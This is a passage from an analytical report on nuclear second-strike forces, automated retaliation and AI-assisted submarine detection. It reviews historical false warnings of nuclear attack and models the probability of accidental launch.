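| State | What would probably survive | Who can order its use | How long it could wait |
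|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Submarines at sea | The president or a successor | Days or longer with submarines, minutes with silo missiles |
| Russia | Submarines at sea, dispersed mobile missiles | The president, with one of two co-signers | Hours or longer if command survives, minutes with silo missiles |
| China | Mobile missiles in tunnels, perhaps submarines | The Central Military Commission | Hours or days, but minutes with the new silos |
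| United Kingdom | One submarine at sea | The prime minister | Days or longer |
| India | Dispersed mobile missiles, perhaps a submarine | A political council under the prime minister | Hours or days if command survives |
| Pakistan | Dispersed mobile missiles | The National Command Authority | Hours or days if command survives |

The United States fits the second-strike argument best. The Congressional Research Service (2026) repeats an estimate that it has about 1,770 deployed warheads. In the ChinaTalk podcast discussion *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Pranay Vaddi says that the country puts a large part of its force on submarines because nobody is better at making them quiet. The argument does not fit its silo missiles, which are the main reason an American president might feel pressed to decide in minutes.

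Russia relies more on land-based missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that they carry about half of its deployed strategic warheads, while *Current status*, a page from the physicist Pavel Podvig's Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces research project, puts the figure at about 930 of some 1,530. But by the Bulletin's figures, 198 of Russia's 324 nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles are on mobile launchers, which are hard to find once they have left their garrisons. Russia also has 13 missile submarines, although several are usually in maintenance.

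Kristensen and colleagues believe that China keeps nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads apart from their launchers. This strongly protects against accidental or unauthorized launch, because a crew can't fire a warhead it doesn't have. But for China to retaliate, the depots and the road and rail units that deliver the warheads must survive along with the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think this is acceptable because an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give crews time to fit the warheads. Analysts describe six alert stages, and even at the fourth, when base commanders gain authority to launch, they may use it only on a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the top military body.

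China may be giving up some of this patience. It has built 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang 2026) reports an American intelligence claim that a third of them hold missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. The Pentagon sees the silos and a probable five early-warning satellites as signs of a move to launch on warning, which Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike". In a 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that a missile would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander launched on the spot instead of evacuating. Outside observers don't know whether the battalion had a nuclear role.

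China's warning system may not be ready for such a policy. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* for the Jamestown Foundation, judge that it probably lacks NORAD's main safeguard, dual phenomenology. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence, in which the writers worried mainly about missed attacks, while American analysts worried more about false alarms. They also report that a Chinese research director recently won praise for removing security measures that slowed down command.

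Still, silos and satellites don't prove that China has changed its policy. Kristensen and colleagues think the silos and satellites could instead let China disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government repeated that it would never use nuclear weapons first. The Center for Global Security Research, in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), calls the worst-case predictions possible but not necessarily the most likely. As long as its tunnels can protect its forces from an attack, China can have silos and still wait before retaliating.

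The United Kingdom bases its whole nuclear force on four submarines and keeps at least one at sea. It has no silos to lose, and for decades it has kept the patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire. But it has so few weapons elsewhere that an enemy who found that submarine would have found nearly the whole force, which isn't true of the larger nuclear powers.

Missile flights between India and Pakistan are probably too short for launch on warning, whether a person or a machine decides. Both states have to plan on absorbing a first strike, so their money would probably be better spent on dispersed launchers and a command system that can survive the loss of the capital. India has a few ballistic missile submarines but much less experience patrolling with them than the older nuclear powers, and Pakistan has none.

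### Whether Russia has more reason to automate

In the same podcast discussion, Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on American and Russian nuclear policy, argues that automation makes more sense for Russia than for the United States. He says an American president can be confident that the forces will carry out an order, and the country has planned extensively for an attack on its leaders, so removing the human decision would add substantial risk for little benefit. He thinks Russia built an automated system because it didn't trust its people to use the weapons and its military was less professional. He adds that nobody could be sure the Russian chain of command would hold after a strike on the leadership.

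McGuire gives no evidence for the distrust, and the best account of the Soviet design gives other reasons for that design. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019) draws on handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on launching before any warhead arrived. Its primary option was to retaliate once the attack was over, because that was easier to prepare for and gave leaders more time to decide. Launching after the first explosions, while the attack was still under way, became possible only in the 1980s, after an expensive programme to harden missiles to fly through nuclear explosions.

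The Soviet Union chose this design because its geography meant it couldn't count on detecting an attack with two kinds of sensor, or on its leaders having time to decide before the first warheads landed. After a warning, leaders could therefore issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible and authorised the military to retaliate if certain conditions were met. These conditions included confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and probably a loss of contact with the leadership.

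This supports half of McGuire's claim. Moscow had better reason than Washington to prepare for the loss of its leaders. But the arrangement Khromov described begins with a human command and waits for explosions, so it is far from a machine that decides by itself. The evidence for it is also largely one insider's notes about a state that no longer exists. Podvig says no outsider really knows whether Russia has a launch-on-warning option now, although he sees no reason the basic principles would have changed. Russia's 2024 doctrine does list reliable data on a missile launch against its territory among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

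The current command rules give Russia a further reason to worry about its leaders. Vladimir Putin's order needs a second signature, from either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. That is a check on a rash president, but more people have to survive. If each of the three had an even chance of living through the attack, independently of the others, the president and at least one co-signer would both be alive only 37.5% of the time, against 50% for a president who could act alone. (This ignores successors, who would improve both figures.)

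Russia's early-warning satellite coverage also has gaps. In March 2025, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025) put the number of working satellites at three, and in December *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025), from the same project, lowered it to perhaps one. A post of 1 January 2026 in the project's *Blog archive* then suggested that the satellites thought dead might still be working, and the project's *Early warning* page lists four that may be working. Reliable detection would probably require ten. According to the March post, the gaps should not cause alarm, because Russia had no such satellites for some years after 2015 and still has a large network of radars.

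Poor warning is a reason to build a command system that can act after the explosions, but a bad reason to build a trigger that fires before them, because the trigger would depend on the same thin coverage. Russia can also protect its orders without having a machine decide. It keeps three Sirena-M modules at Yurya, which are based on an intercontinental missile. Kristensen and colleagues believe the modules carry no warheads and would transmit launch codes as a backup, so they could pass on an order that a person had given.

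### Whether better sensing could expose the hidden forces

This argument assumes that hidden weapons stay hidden. Shanahan warns that artificial intelligence that could reliably locate submarines or mobile launchers would weaken confidence in retaliation and give states a reason to strike first. He doesn't claim that anyone has such a system.

McGuire and Vaddi disagree about how soon the oceans might become transparent. McGuire is "profoundly worried" because artificial intelligence can pick faint signals out of noise. He doubts that a vessel hundreds of feet long can stay hidden, and he wouldn't bet on concealment even over the next five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think transparent oceans are close, and he expects submarine operators to use the same tools to avoid detection. Both have held senior government posts and may know things they can't discuss, but neither supports his forecast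 with a trial or a measured detection rate. Neither they nor Shanahan point to any demonstrated system that can reliably follow quiet submarines across an open ocean.

Even a fairly accurate classifier would produce many false contacts when searching the ocean for a submarine. A patrol area of a million square kilometres contains 10,000 squares of 10 kilometres a side. If one submarine is in the area, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the empty squares produces about 100 false contacts alongside the real one. A second pass would cut these to about one if its errors were independent of the first, but a wreck or a noisy current could cause a false contact on every pass. The attacker would also have to track the submarine until a weapon arrived.

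The attacker also has to find every submarine at once. If he has an independent 50% chance of finding each of five submarines, he finds all five about 3% of the time. If the chance is 90%, he finds all five 59% of the time, so there is a 41% chance that at least one escapes, compared with 10% if only one is at sea. However, independence is doubtful. A weakness shared by all submarines of one class could let him find all five together, in which case five would be little better than one.

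Better submarine detection could cause trouble without making the oceans completely transparent. Vaddi thinks even a 10% increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces.

Mobile launchers may be the easier targets, which would hurt Russia and China more than the United States. Vaddi describes a hypothetical American attempt to hit one in a forest. Because the intelligence is slightly old, the truck may have moved, so the attacker might use two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it. Conventional drones already circling nearby could strike much faster. Russia seems to be taking precautions. It has deployed the Peresvet laser with at least five of its mobile missile divisions, possibly to blind spy satellites.

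If sensing did improve this much, it would undermine the second-strike argument, but it would not make every kind of automation useful. A trigger that waits for explosions would act only after the submarines and launchers had been destroyed. Governments would therefore be under pressure to launch on warning, by machine or by hand, which is the policy with the most false launches. Shanahan thinks the danger would be even more acute if a state combined such surveillance with automated decisions or launches. A government with time to prepare could also build more submarines, make them quieter, or spread its warheads over different kinds of launcher. Even McGuire would not scrap the next American class of missile submarines.

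### Protecting the order instead of replacing the person

O'Brien proposes several ways to preserve human command through an attack, including mobile command posts and redundant infrastructure. He calls them affordable and well understood, though he gives no costs.

A command post in an aircraft or a truck serves the always side because it has no fixed location for an enemy to target. A person still judges whether the attack is real, so the post adds far less risk of a false launch than an automatic trigger would. Each extra post does add some risk on the never side, because a post that can send a valid order could also be used to send an unauthorised one. The crews therefore need codes that no single officer controls. Aircraft also run out of fuel. O'Brien suggests restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's plane, which would give the president some extra hours to work out what has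 happened.

Hardened and duplicated communications help on both sides of the dilemma. A link that survives the first explosions can carry an order to retaliate, an order to stop, or the news that the warning was false. The duplicates have to fail in different ways, since a single software fault could disable every transmitter that runs the same code. Cost limits this protection, and Feaver and Geers doubt that any government could harden its communications against every worst case.

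A longer and better prepared line of succession is probably the cheapest improvement. Deputies who live in different places, know the plans and can prove their identity to the forces raise the chance that someone with authority survives. But more people would then hold that authority, and two of them might give conflicting orders after a confused attack.

O'Brien also mentions sending submarines out with a letter of last resort, a leader's sealed instructions for the captain to open if the government is gone. Unlike the other measures, this covers the case in which nobody with authority is left alive. The captain has to judge from inside the submarine whether radio silence means that the country has been destroyed or only that a transmitter has failed, but he can take days to decide.

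## False warnings of nuclear attack and what stopped them

A state that waits for explosions before retaliating learns that an alarm was false when nothing explodes. In five well-known cases between 1960 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian officers found out sooner, usually within minutes. An automatic trigger would have had to identify the alarms as false from whatever data its designers had given it.

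The evidence on these cases is very uneven. The American government has released memoranda, command histories and investigators' findings. Outsiders know about the Soviet and Russian cases mostly from participants who talked about them afterwards.

### The American alarms

In the late 1950s the United States began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of huge radars to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The first site, at Thule in Greenland, started limited operation around 1 October 1960. Each of its antennas sent out two flat beams, one above the other, so that a computer could estimate an object's path from where it crossed them. On 5 October the rising moon crossed the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, this set off a level five alarm at NORAD, the highest level.

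The computer would also have predicted roughly where a real missile would land. It predicted no impact points for the moon, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, adds that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, did the same. Neither history records how long this took.

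Later accounts have added details to the story. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the radar reported a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, a figure that appears in neither official history. Popular accounts also say that officers were reassured because Khrushchev was in New York. He was there, but neither history mentions it. NORAD had no second radar site to check with, and a shortage of money had delayed the tracking radar that would have reduced Thule's false alarms.

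By 1979 the American command posts had a formal procedure for doubtful warnings, which Hart and Goldwater describe in their Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Duty officers began with a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but as of October 1980 nobody had called one.

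On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed over 200 submarine missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at SAC and at the Pentagon's command centre noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine missiles either. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. Meanwhile, NORAD had sent up fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a set of memoranda written mainly by Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, gives the official account.

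The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that software under test had somehow crossed into the live display, and it calls newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

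Accounts of that morning also differ on timing and alert levels. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to declare that there was no attack. The eight minutes may be measured to a different end point from Brown's six. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews boarded their planes and missile crews went to the highest alert, whereas Brown told President Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Brown had better information, but he had a reason to be reassuring.

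At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a fault caused SAC's display to show two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected none. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required this on any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command centre also began to receive warnings of submarine-launched missiles.

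Hart and Goldwater trace the false warnings to one integrated circuit in the equipment that turned NORAD's warnings into messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to test its lines, and these normally reported zero missiles. The faulty circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what the other posts were receiving. Even so, officers at all the posts rejected the warnings within minutes, because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no sensible pattern of attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

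The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to close the incident. But any such conference also made the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepare for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

Three days later, NORAD found the fault by running the system in the same configuration. The system sent out false warnings again, and SAC's crews started their engines again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, says the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, but *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists it as a threat assessment conference.

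Some lesser alarms in the same months had other causes. On 5 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), a radar site not yet in service ran a simulation, and one simulated target was mistaken for a real one. Ten days later, the Soviet Union launched real missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reports that the conference call ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

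On 3 October 1979, a coastal radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the warning call. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

That call may lie behind a famous story about the 9 November alarm. Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. This account is hard to reconcile with Brown's memorandum, in which officers doubted the warning almost at once.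 Brzezinski or Gates may have confused two alarms, in which case the November alarm did not go beyond the threat assessment conference.

### The Soviet and Russian alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the command bunker south of Moscow, decided the warning was false. Accounts differ on whether he kept it from his superiors or telephoned them to say the system had malfunctioned. The usual explanation of the fault is that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellites' sensors.

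Most of this rests on what Petrov told journalists years later. He said that he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the warning system because it was new and had been rushed into service. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not have detected real missiles until these rose above the horizon, so the lack of a detection was little evidence of a false alarm when he first had to decide. He later said he had been far from certain.

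On 25 January 1995, a large research rocket was launched from the Norwegian coast. The Arms Control Association writes that it looked on Russian radar like the opening phase of an American nuclear attack, and President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system in response. A single missile fired first from a submarine could be meant to blind radars or cut communications before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was not heading towards Russia.

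### Whether an automatic trigger would have fired

The last three columns of the table give the likely result if a machine had controlled the launch and had required a report from one sensor, matching reports from two independent sensors, or a confirmed nuclear explosion.

| Case | Fault | Time to reject it | Highest level reached | What contradicted it | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Confirmed detonation |
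|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Not recorded | NORAD and SAC | No predicted impact points | Fires on the alarm level, holds if it needs impact points | Holds | Holds |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test attack on the live display | About 6 to 8 minutes | Threat assessment conference | Quiet satellites and radars | Fires only if it reads NORAD's computer | Holds if it reads the sensors directly | Holds |
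| NORAD, June 1980 | Failed chip in message equipment | Minutes | Threat assessment conference | Quiet sensors, displays that disagreed | Fires only if it reads NORAD's messages | Holds if it reads the sensors directly | Holds |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Minutes, by Petrov's account | Unclear above Petrov | Only five missiles, later no radar track | Fires if five missiles are enough | Probably holds | Holds |
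| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Real rocket taken for a missile | Minutes, no official timing | The president, by his own account | A path away from Russia | Probably fires if one missile is enough | Record too thin to say | Holds |

A one-sensor trigger could have fired in any of the five cases, but for the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 that depends on where the trigger got its data. No sensor reported an attack in either case. The errors arose in the computer that generated NORAD's display and in the equipment that sent out its messages. A trigger at SAC that relied on NORAD's data would have received a warning of an attack, but one connected directly to a satellite would not have.

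In June 1980, Strategic Air Command (SAC) had something close to a one-sensor trigger, although a person carried it out. The duty officer had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and a faulty chip caused him to do so twice in four days. The alert had crews start their engines, a step that is easy to undo. Afterwards, SAC changed the rule so that under most conditions the duty officer first had to compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors.

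The two-sensor trigger does much better, but only if the sensors are independent. Thule's lower and upper radar fans looked like two detectors, but the moon crossed both. The 1979 exercise data might well have set off a trigger that took both satellite and radar reports from NORAD's computer, because a realistic test would simulate reports that agreed. The released documents don't show how the simulated data were arranged, so outsiders can't be sure.

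The 1995 rocket was real, so one kind of sensor could have detected its hot engine and another its solid body, and both could still have misidentified it. It isn't clear that Russia's satellites could see the stretch of coast it was launched from, since they mainly watched the American missile fields. The Soviet training launches of March 1980 pose the same problem of identification. To avoid firing in such a case, an automated trigger would need an estimate of where the missile is going, and the first estimate may be too broad to help.

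A trigger that waited for a confirmed detonation would not have fired in any of the five cases, because nothing exploded. This is good evidence for waiting, but weaker evidence of how well a detonation detector would work, because none of the cases involved a false report of an explosion or a real but accidental one. The United States built such a detector, the Bomb Alarm System, which Wainstein and colleagues describe as a network of optical sensors on lines leased from Western Union, and its equipment could fail like any other.

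### What a machine could have checked

Officers rejected the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 mainly by checking the sensors directly. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes them checking the raw satellite data and the radars around the country. A machine can do this faster than a person. It can also compare the numbers received at different posts, which would have exposed the faulty chip behind the 1980 alarm at once. After June 1980, NORAD's engineers added error-checking codes to its messages and an alarm that sounded whenever an attack warning went out.

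They could add those checks because they now knew about the fault. The same thing happened at Thule. Engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but then passing vehicles and test equipment caused false reports. After they had dealt with those, satellites and satellite debris began setting off both fans. Ray describes these as problems solved, which they were, but each fault had to happen before anybody wrote a rule against it, and until then NORAD's staff had to recognise it themselves. An automatic trigger connected from the first day would have received the moon's echoes before engineers had filtered them out.

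A designer could also easily program a safeguard against reacting to a small attack, such as a minimum of 50 missiles. That minimum would have kept the trigger from firing in 1983 and 1995. It would not have helped in November 1979, when the warning screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, because somebody had designed that simulated attack to look convincing. A minimum also lets an adversary avoid automatic retaliation by launching fewer missiles. A few submarine missiles aimed at the capital and the main command posts would fall below it, yet that is just the sort of attack that automatic retaliation is supposed to answer.

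Political context is much harder to turn into a rule, and it can mislead people too. Petrov's alarm came less than a month after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might "have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" in 1983. The review concerns the wider war scare, but it suggests that the political news would have given a Soviet officer more reason to believe the satellite warning. In 1995, by contrast, relations were fairly good and Russia had no reason to expect an attack.

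Each of these alarms looked more serious in its first minute than in its tenth, and a designer can require a delay before retaliation as easily as a minimum number of missiles. But a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast may arrive within ten minutes, so a delay long enough to expose a false alarm can also leave too little time to respond to a real attack.

Petrov seems to have gone further outside his procedure than anyone else in these cases. The system rated its warning as reliable and no other sensor could yet contradict it, but he called it false. A program could have reproduced his rule about five missiles, but not his distrust of the equipment unless its builders had shared that distrust. The Americans mostly followed their procedures, which were to compare sources and talk to each other. The officer who called a conference to end the June alarm was improvising a little,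 and the automatic part of that procedure put an extra command post in the air.

Disbelieving warnings can also weaken the "always" side of the dilemma, because crews may fail to respond to a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion at the command posts after everyone had agreed that the June data were wrong. They asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data, which has never happened.

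### Luck or a working system

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring on the whole. He said a freak error had put the warning system under severe stress, but the separate data paths had exposed the error and people had used good judgement. Hart and Goldwater reached much the same conclusion about the false warnings of June 1980. They found that "the total system worked properly" because people had corrected the false information from the machines, and that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war.

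Others who knew the system were less comfortable. Four years after its 1981 report, GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Brown himself sounded more worried by June 1980, when he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

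Scott Sagan makes the best-developed criticism, which the National Security Archive summarises. He argues that the false alarms were symptoms of a badly designed command system, and that officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if there had been a serious crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or gone further. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, adds that the United States weakened its safeguards in the late 1970s, when it added an option to launch under attack to its war plans.

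The two sides are partly answering different questions. The officials have the stronger case that the United States did not come close to firing in November 1979 or June 1980. The sensors detected no attack, doubts arose almost immediately, and there is no good evidence that either alarm reached the president. Sagan asks whether the same arrangements would have worked under worse conditions, and their success on a calm night in June doesn't answer that.

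On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, a radar crew in New Jersey was running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. According to Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, the crew reported a missile heading for Florida. The predicted time of impact passed and nothing exploded. Both optimists and pessimists about nuclear safety can cite this case, since two harmless events coincided at about the worst possible moment and still nobody fired. It probably supports Sagan's pessimism more, because the absence of an explosion showed that the warning was false, and a government prepared to launch on warning would not have waited for that evidence.

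It is harder to judge how close the 1983 false alarm came to causing a launch. The public evidence is one man's memory against another man's notes, and it somewhat favours the view that other safeguards remained after Petrov. On Gennady Khromov's account of Soviet planning, a launch would still have required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If Khromov is right, Petrov stopped only one of several steps towards a launch, and the next radar reports would have shown an empty sky. If he is wrong, or if the leaders had ignored their own plans that night, Petrov may have been all that prevented a nuclear war, as the popular version holds. Had he passed the warning on as genuine, it would have reached frightened leaders in a very tense year, with only minutes left.

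In 1995 the alarm reached the president, if Yeltsin's account is true. No one has shown that an alarm reached a national leader in the other four cases, so by that measure this was the most serious. Yet activating the command system only lets the president confer with his commanders and, if he chooses, give an order. No public evidence shows that Yeltsin came close to giving one. The main evidence for what he did is his own statement, and he stood to gain from appearing alert and in charge. There was less fear than in 1983, but there was a real object in the air, which is harder to dismiss than the reflection that caused the 1983 alarm.

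### What the missing records do to a count

These cases are known because somebody leaked, released or boasted about them. The false warnings of the Cuban missile crisis stayed almost unknown for many years. In 2012 the public learned of a third false alert in the spring of 1980, on 28 May. In November 1979 officials let a New York Times reporter believe that the warning had not been urgent enough to reach top officials. The National Security Archive fought for 12 years to obtain the review of the 1983 war scare.

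Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody tracked how often NORAD's computers and communications equipment sent out false information. No later release of documents can fill that gap. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Any total therefore depends on whether it includes every odd signal or only those that led to aircraft being moved, and this choice greatly affects any yearly rate calculated from it.

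The list of known Soviet and Russian false alarms is much shorter, but that is poor evidence that the Soviet system made fewer mistakes. Petrov's story became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the 1995 alarm became famous because a president talked about it. There may have been dozens of others that ended with a telephone call and a logbook entry and never became public. China has no comparable public record, and its early-warning satellites are recent, so the absence of known Chinese false alarms is very weak evidence of how its equipment or officers would perform.

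People rejected all of the known false alarms in time, but if they had failed even once, there might be nobody left to compile the list. This record therefore doesn't prove that the system is sound, because an unsound one could have done as well for a few decades by luck.

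## What error rate the false-alarm record allows

No false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch, which puts some limit on how often false alarms can be expected to cause one. Calculating that limit requires a count of the alarms, and the best published count covers only seven years of the American system.

### What NORAD counted

Marsh took the figures from an Air Force letter of February 1984. They correspond to the three levels at which American officers reviewed a warning: missile display, threat assessment and missile attack conferences. Most display conferences were routine, often called because a change to the sensors had produced unusual readings.

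By 1985 NORAD's commander called a threat assessment conference only if the sensor site's own display also showed the possible threat. A missile attack conference, the only one to include the president, normally required reports from two different kinds of sensor.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
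| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, NORAD evaluated 999 possible threats, about 143 a year. It held six threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

Marsh attributes the almost sixfold growth in possible threats to new, more sensitive sensors that needed calibrating, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's criteria for calling a conference. A new procedure may also explain some of the fall in threat assessments to zero after 1980. In all six cases before then, the sensor site had seen nothing, and under the later procedure NORAD's commander would probably have gone no further.

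Even the figure of two for 1980 may be one too low, because GAO also counted the disputed alarm of 6 June.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD has released no alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The paper's model, built nearly thirty years later, still uses these seven rows.

### Alarms that outlast the time to decide

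A false alarm is most dangerous when officers can't show that it is false before leaders have to decide. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the sequence of warning and launch on this basis in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless their country had adopted launch on warning, and they cited evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt it in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they concluded that under launch on warning there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

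That 50% applies only once a lengthy crisis has begun. Wallace and his colleagues did not estimate how often such crises happen, and a leader who received the alarm might still refuse to fire.

A simplified version shows how such a figure can arise. If the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *y* minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−w/y). Barrett and colleagues, in their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), use a typical *y* of 3.5 minutes, based on the earlier work. They put the American decision time under launch on warning at about 20 minutes for land-based missiles and 3 minutes for submarine missiles.

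At NORAD's average rate, a 30-day crisis would contain about 12 possible threats. If leaders had 20 minutes to decide each time, the chance that at least one alarm would last longer than that would be about 4%. With 10 minutes it would be about 50%, and with 3 minutes it would be close to 100%. The chance depends far more on where the missiles seem to be coming from, which affects how long leaders have to decide, than on the exact number of alarms.

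Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for treating every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, even though NORAD settled most of them with its usual checks. She also pointed out that delay can be "a blessing in disguise", because if the screens show an impact due in 10 minutes and the officers are still arguing after 15, there was probably no missile. But this does not help a government that has to launch before the predicted impact.

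### One year or 19,467 years

Marsh's estimates differ greatly between launch on warning and launch under attack. Under her definition of launch on warning, an alarm from one kind of sensor is enough to launch, provided the sensor site confirms the reported attack. She divided six threat assessment conferences by six years, so the expected wait for an accidental war would be at least a year. (Her table covers seven years, which would make it 14 months.) The wait could be much longer, because the alarm would have to last and the president would have to act on it. The sensor site also never confirmed an attack in those six cases.

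Launch under attack requires two different kinds of sensor to report the same attack. Marsh assumed that false alarms arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, which is what statisticians call a Poisson process. For a 30-minute missile flight, with 3 minutes needed to carry out the launch order, a second alarm would have to come within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of that is

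27 ÷ (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.000051.

This gives an expected wait of 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles she allowed only 9 minutes, which gives a wait of 58,400 years. She regarded the first figure as a minimum, since the two alarms would also have to come from different kinds of sensor and indicate roughly the same launch and impact areas.

The calculation is correct, but its result depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. If one alarm in 1,000 came from a fault that misled both kinds of sensor, such faults alone would cause a double alarm once in 1,000 years. Marsh's data give good reason to worry about such faults. The faulty chip of June 1980 sat downstream of both kinds of sensor and caused both of that month's alarms, so those two alarms were not independent.

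The result also depends heavily on what counts as an alarm. With *λ* alarms a year and a window of *k* years, close pairs occur at a rate of *λ²k* a year. Counting 143 possible threats a year, instead of one threat assessment conference, gives a close pair about once a year. Few of those pairs would share a launch point and a target, but a designer would need to know how few, and the published counts don't include that number.

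### Calm years and crises

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built the most detailed of these models. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works backwards through everything that must go wrong. In calm periods, a false alarm must reach the level of a threat assessment conference, then that of a missile attack conference, and then a leader must decide to launch. During a crisis, lesser alarms can also reach the leader if officers fail to resolve them in time. (Another branch covers nuclear terrorism that looks like a missile attack, but it adds little to the total.)

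For each route, the model multiplies the yearly rate of alarms by the chance that each later safeguard fails, and then adds up the routes. Because nobody knows most of these values, Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. Their preprint of June 2013 gives these yearly probabilities that either the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm:

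| | Launch possible in calm or crisis | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The interval in the first column runs from about one launch in 5,000 years to one in 14 years, a range that includes both a remote danger and an intolerable one.

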